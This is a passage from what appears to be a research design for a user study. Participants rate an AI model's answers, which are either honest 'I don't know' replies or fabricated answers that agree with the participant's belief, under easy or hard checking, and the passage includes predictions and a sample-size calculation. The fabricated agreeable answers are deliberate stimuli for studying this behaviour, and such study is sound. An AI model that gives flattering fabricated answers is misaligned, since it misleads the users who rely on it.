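The assistant answers another 12 questions correctly, so 16 of the 20 answers each person sees are right, and the researchers can truthfully say that the assistant is right 80% of the time when it answers. All replies are the same length, and each "I don't know" comes with a reason and a suggestion for where to look.

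Half of the participants can check each reply by opening a short verified passage, while the other half have to find the same passage in a long document. The extra effort should come from searching rather than waiting, because a delay can itself prompt people to think. Everyone starts with a bonus of $7.20 and loses 30 cents for each wrong final answer.

Participants rate each reply's accuracy and their satisfaction with it, with "I can't tell" and "not applicable" as options for accuracy. The researchers record whether participants check the reply and what they finally answer. At the end, participants learn the truth and rate their satisfaction again. The researchers repeat a few questions a week later to test whether the ratings are stable.

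Suppose a participant is 80% sure of their belief and would pay 3 cents to avoid checking an answer when checking is easy and 9 cents when it is hard. If first ratings follow the checking model, "I don't know" should tie with contrary answers when checking is easy. When checking is hard, it should rank above contrary answers but fall further behind agreeable ones. If only confirmation bias matters, the difficulty of checking should make no difference. If people simply dislike getting no answer, "I don't know" should rank below contrary answers even when checking is easy.

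The main comparison is how much the gap between agreeable fabricated answers and "I don't know" grows when checking is hard. Suppose each person's average gap varies with a standard deviation of 1.2 points on a five-point scale. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points between the two halves, each half needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.2²/0.3² ≈ 250 people.

This counts each person once, so the study needs about 500 participants.

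The second ratings would show whether people value honesty itself or only its results. Among participants whose belief was wrong, those who received a fabricated answer that matched their belief should skip the check and lose 30 cents. Those who received "I don't know" should check and avoid the loss if checking is easy, but if it is hard, they should also skip it and lose 30 cents. In that case, people who judge only by results should rate "I don't know" no higher than the fabricated answer, while people who value honesty should still rate it higher.
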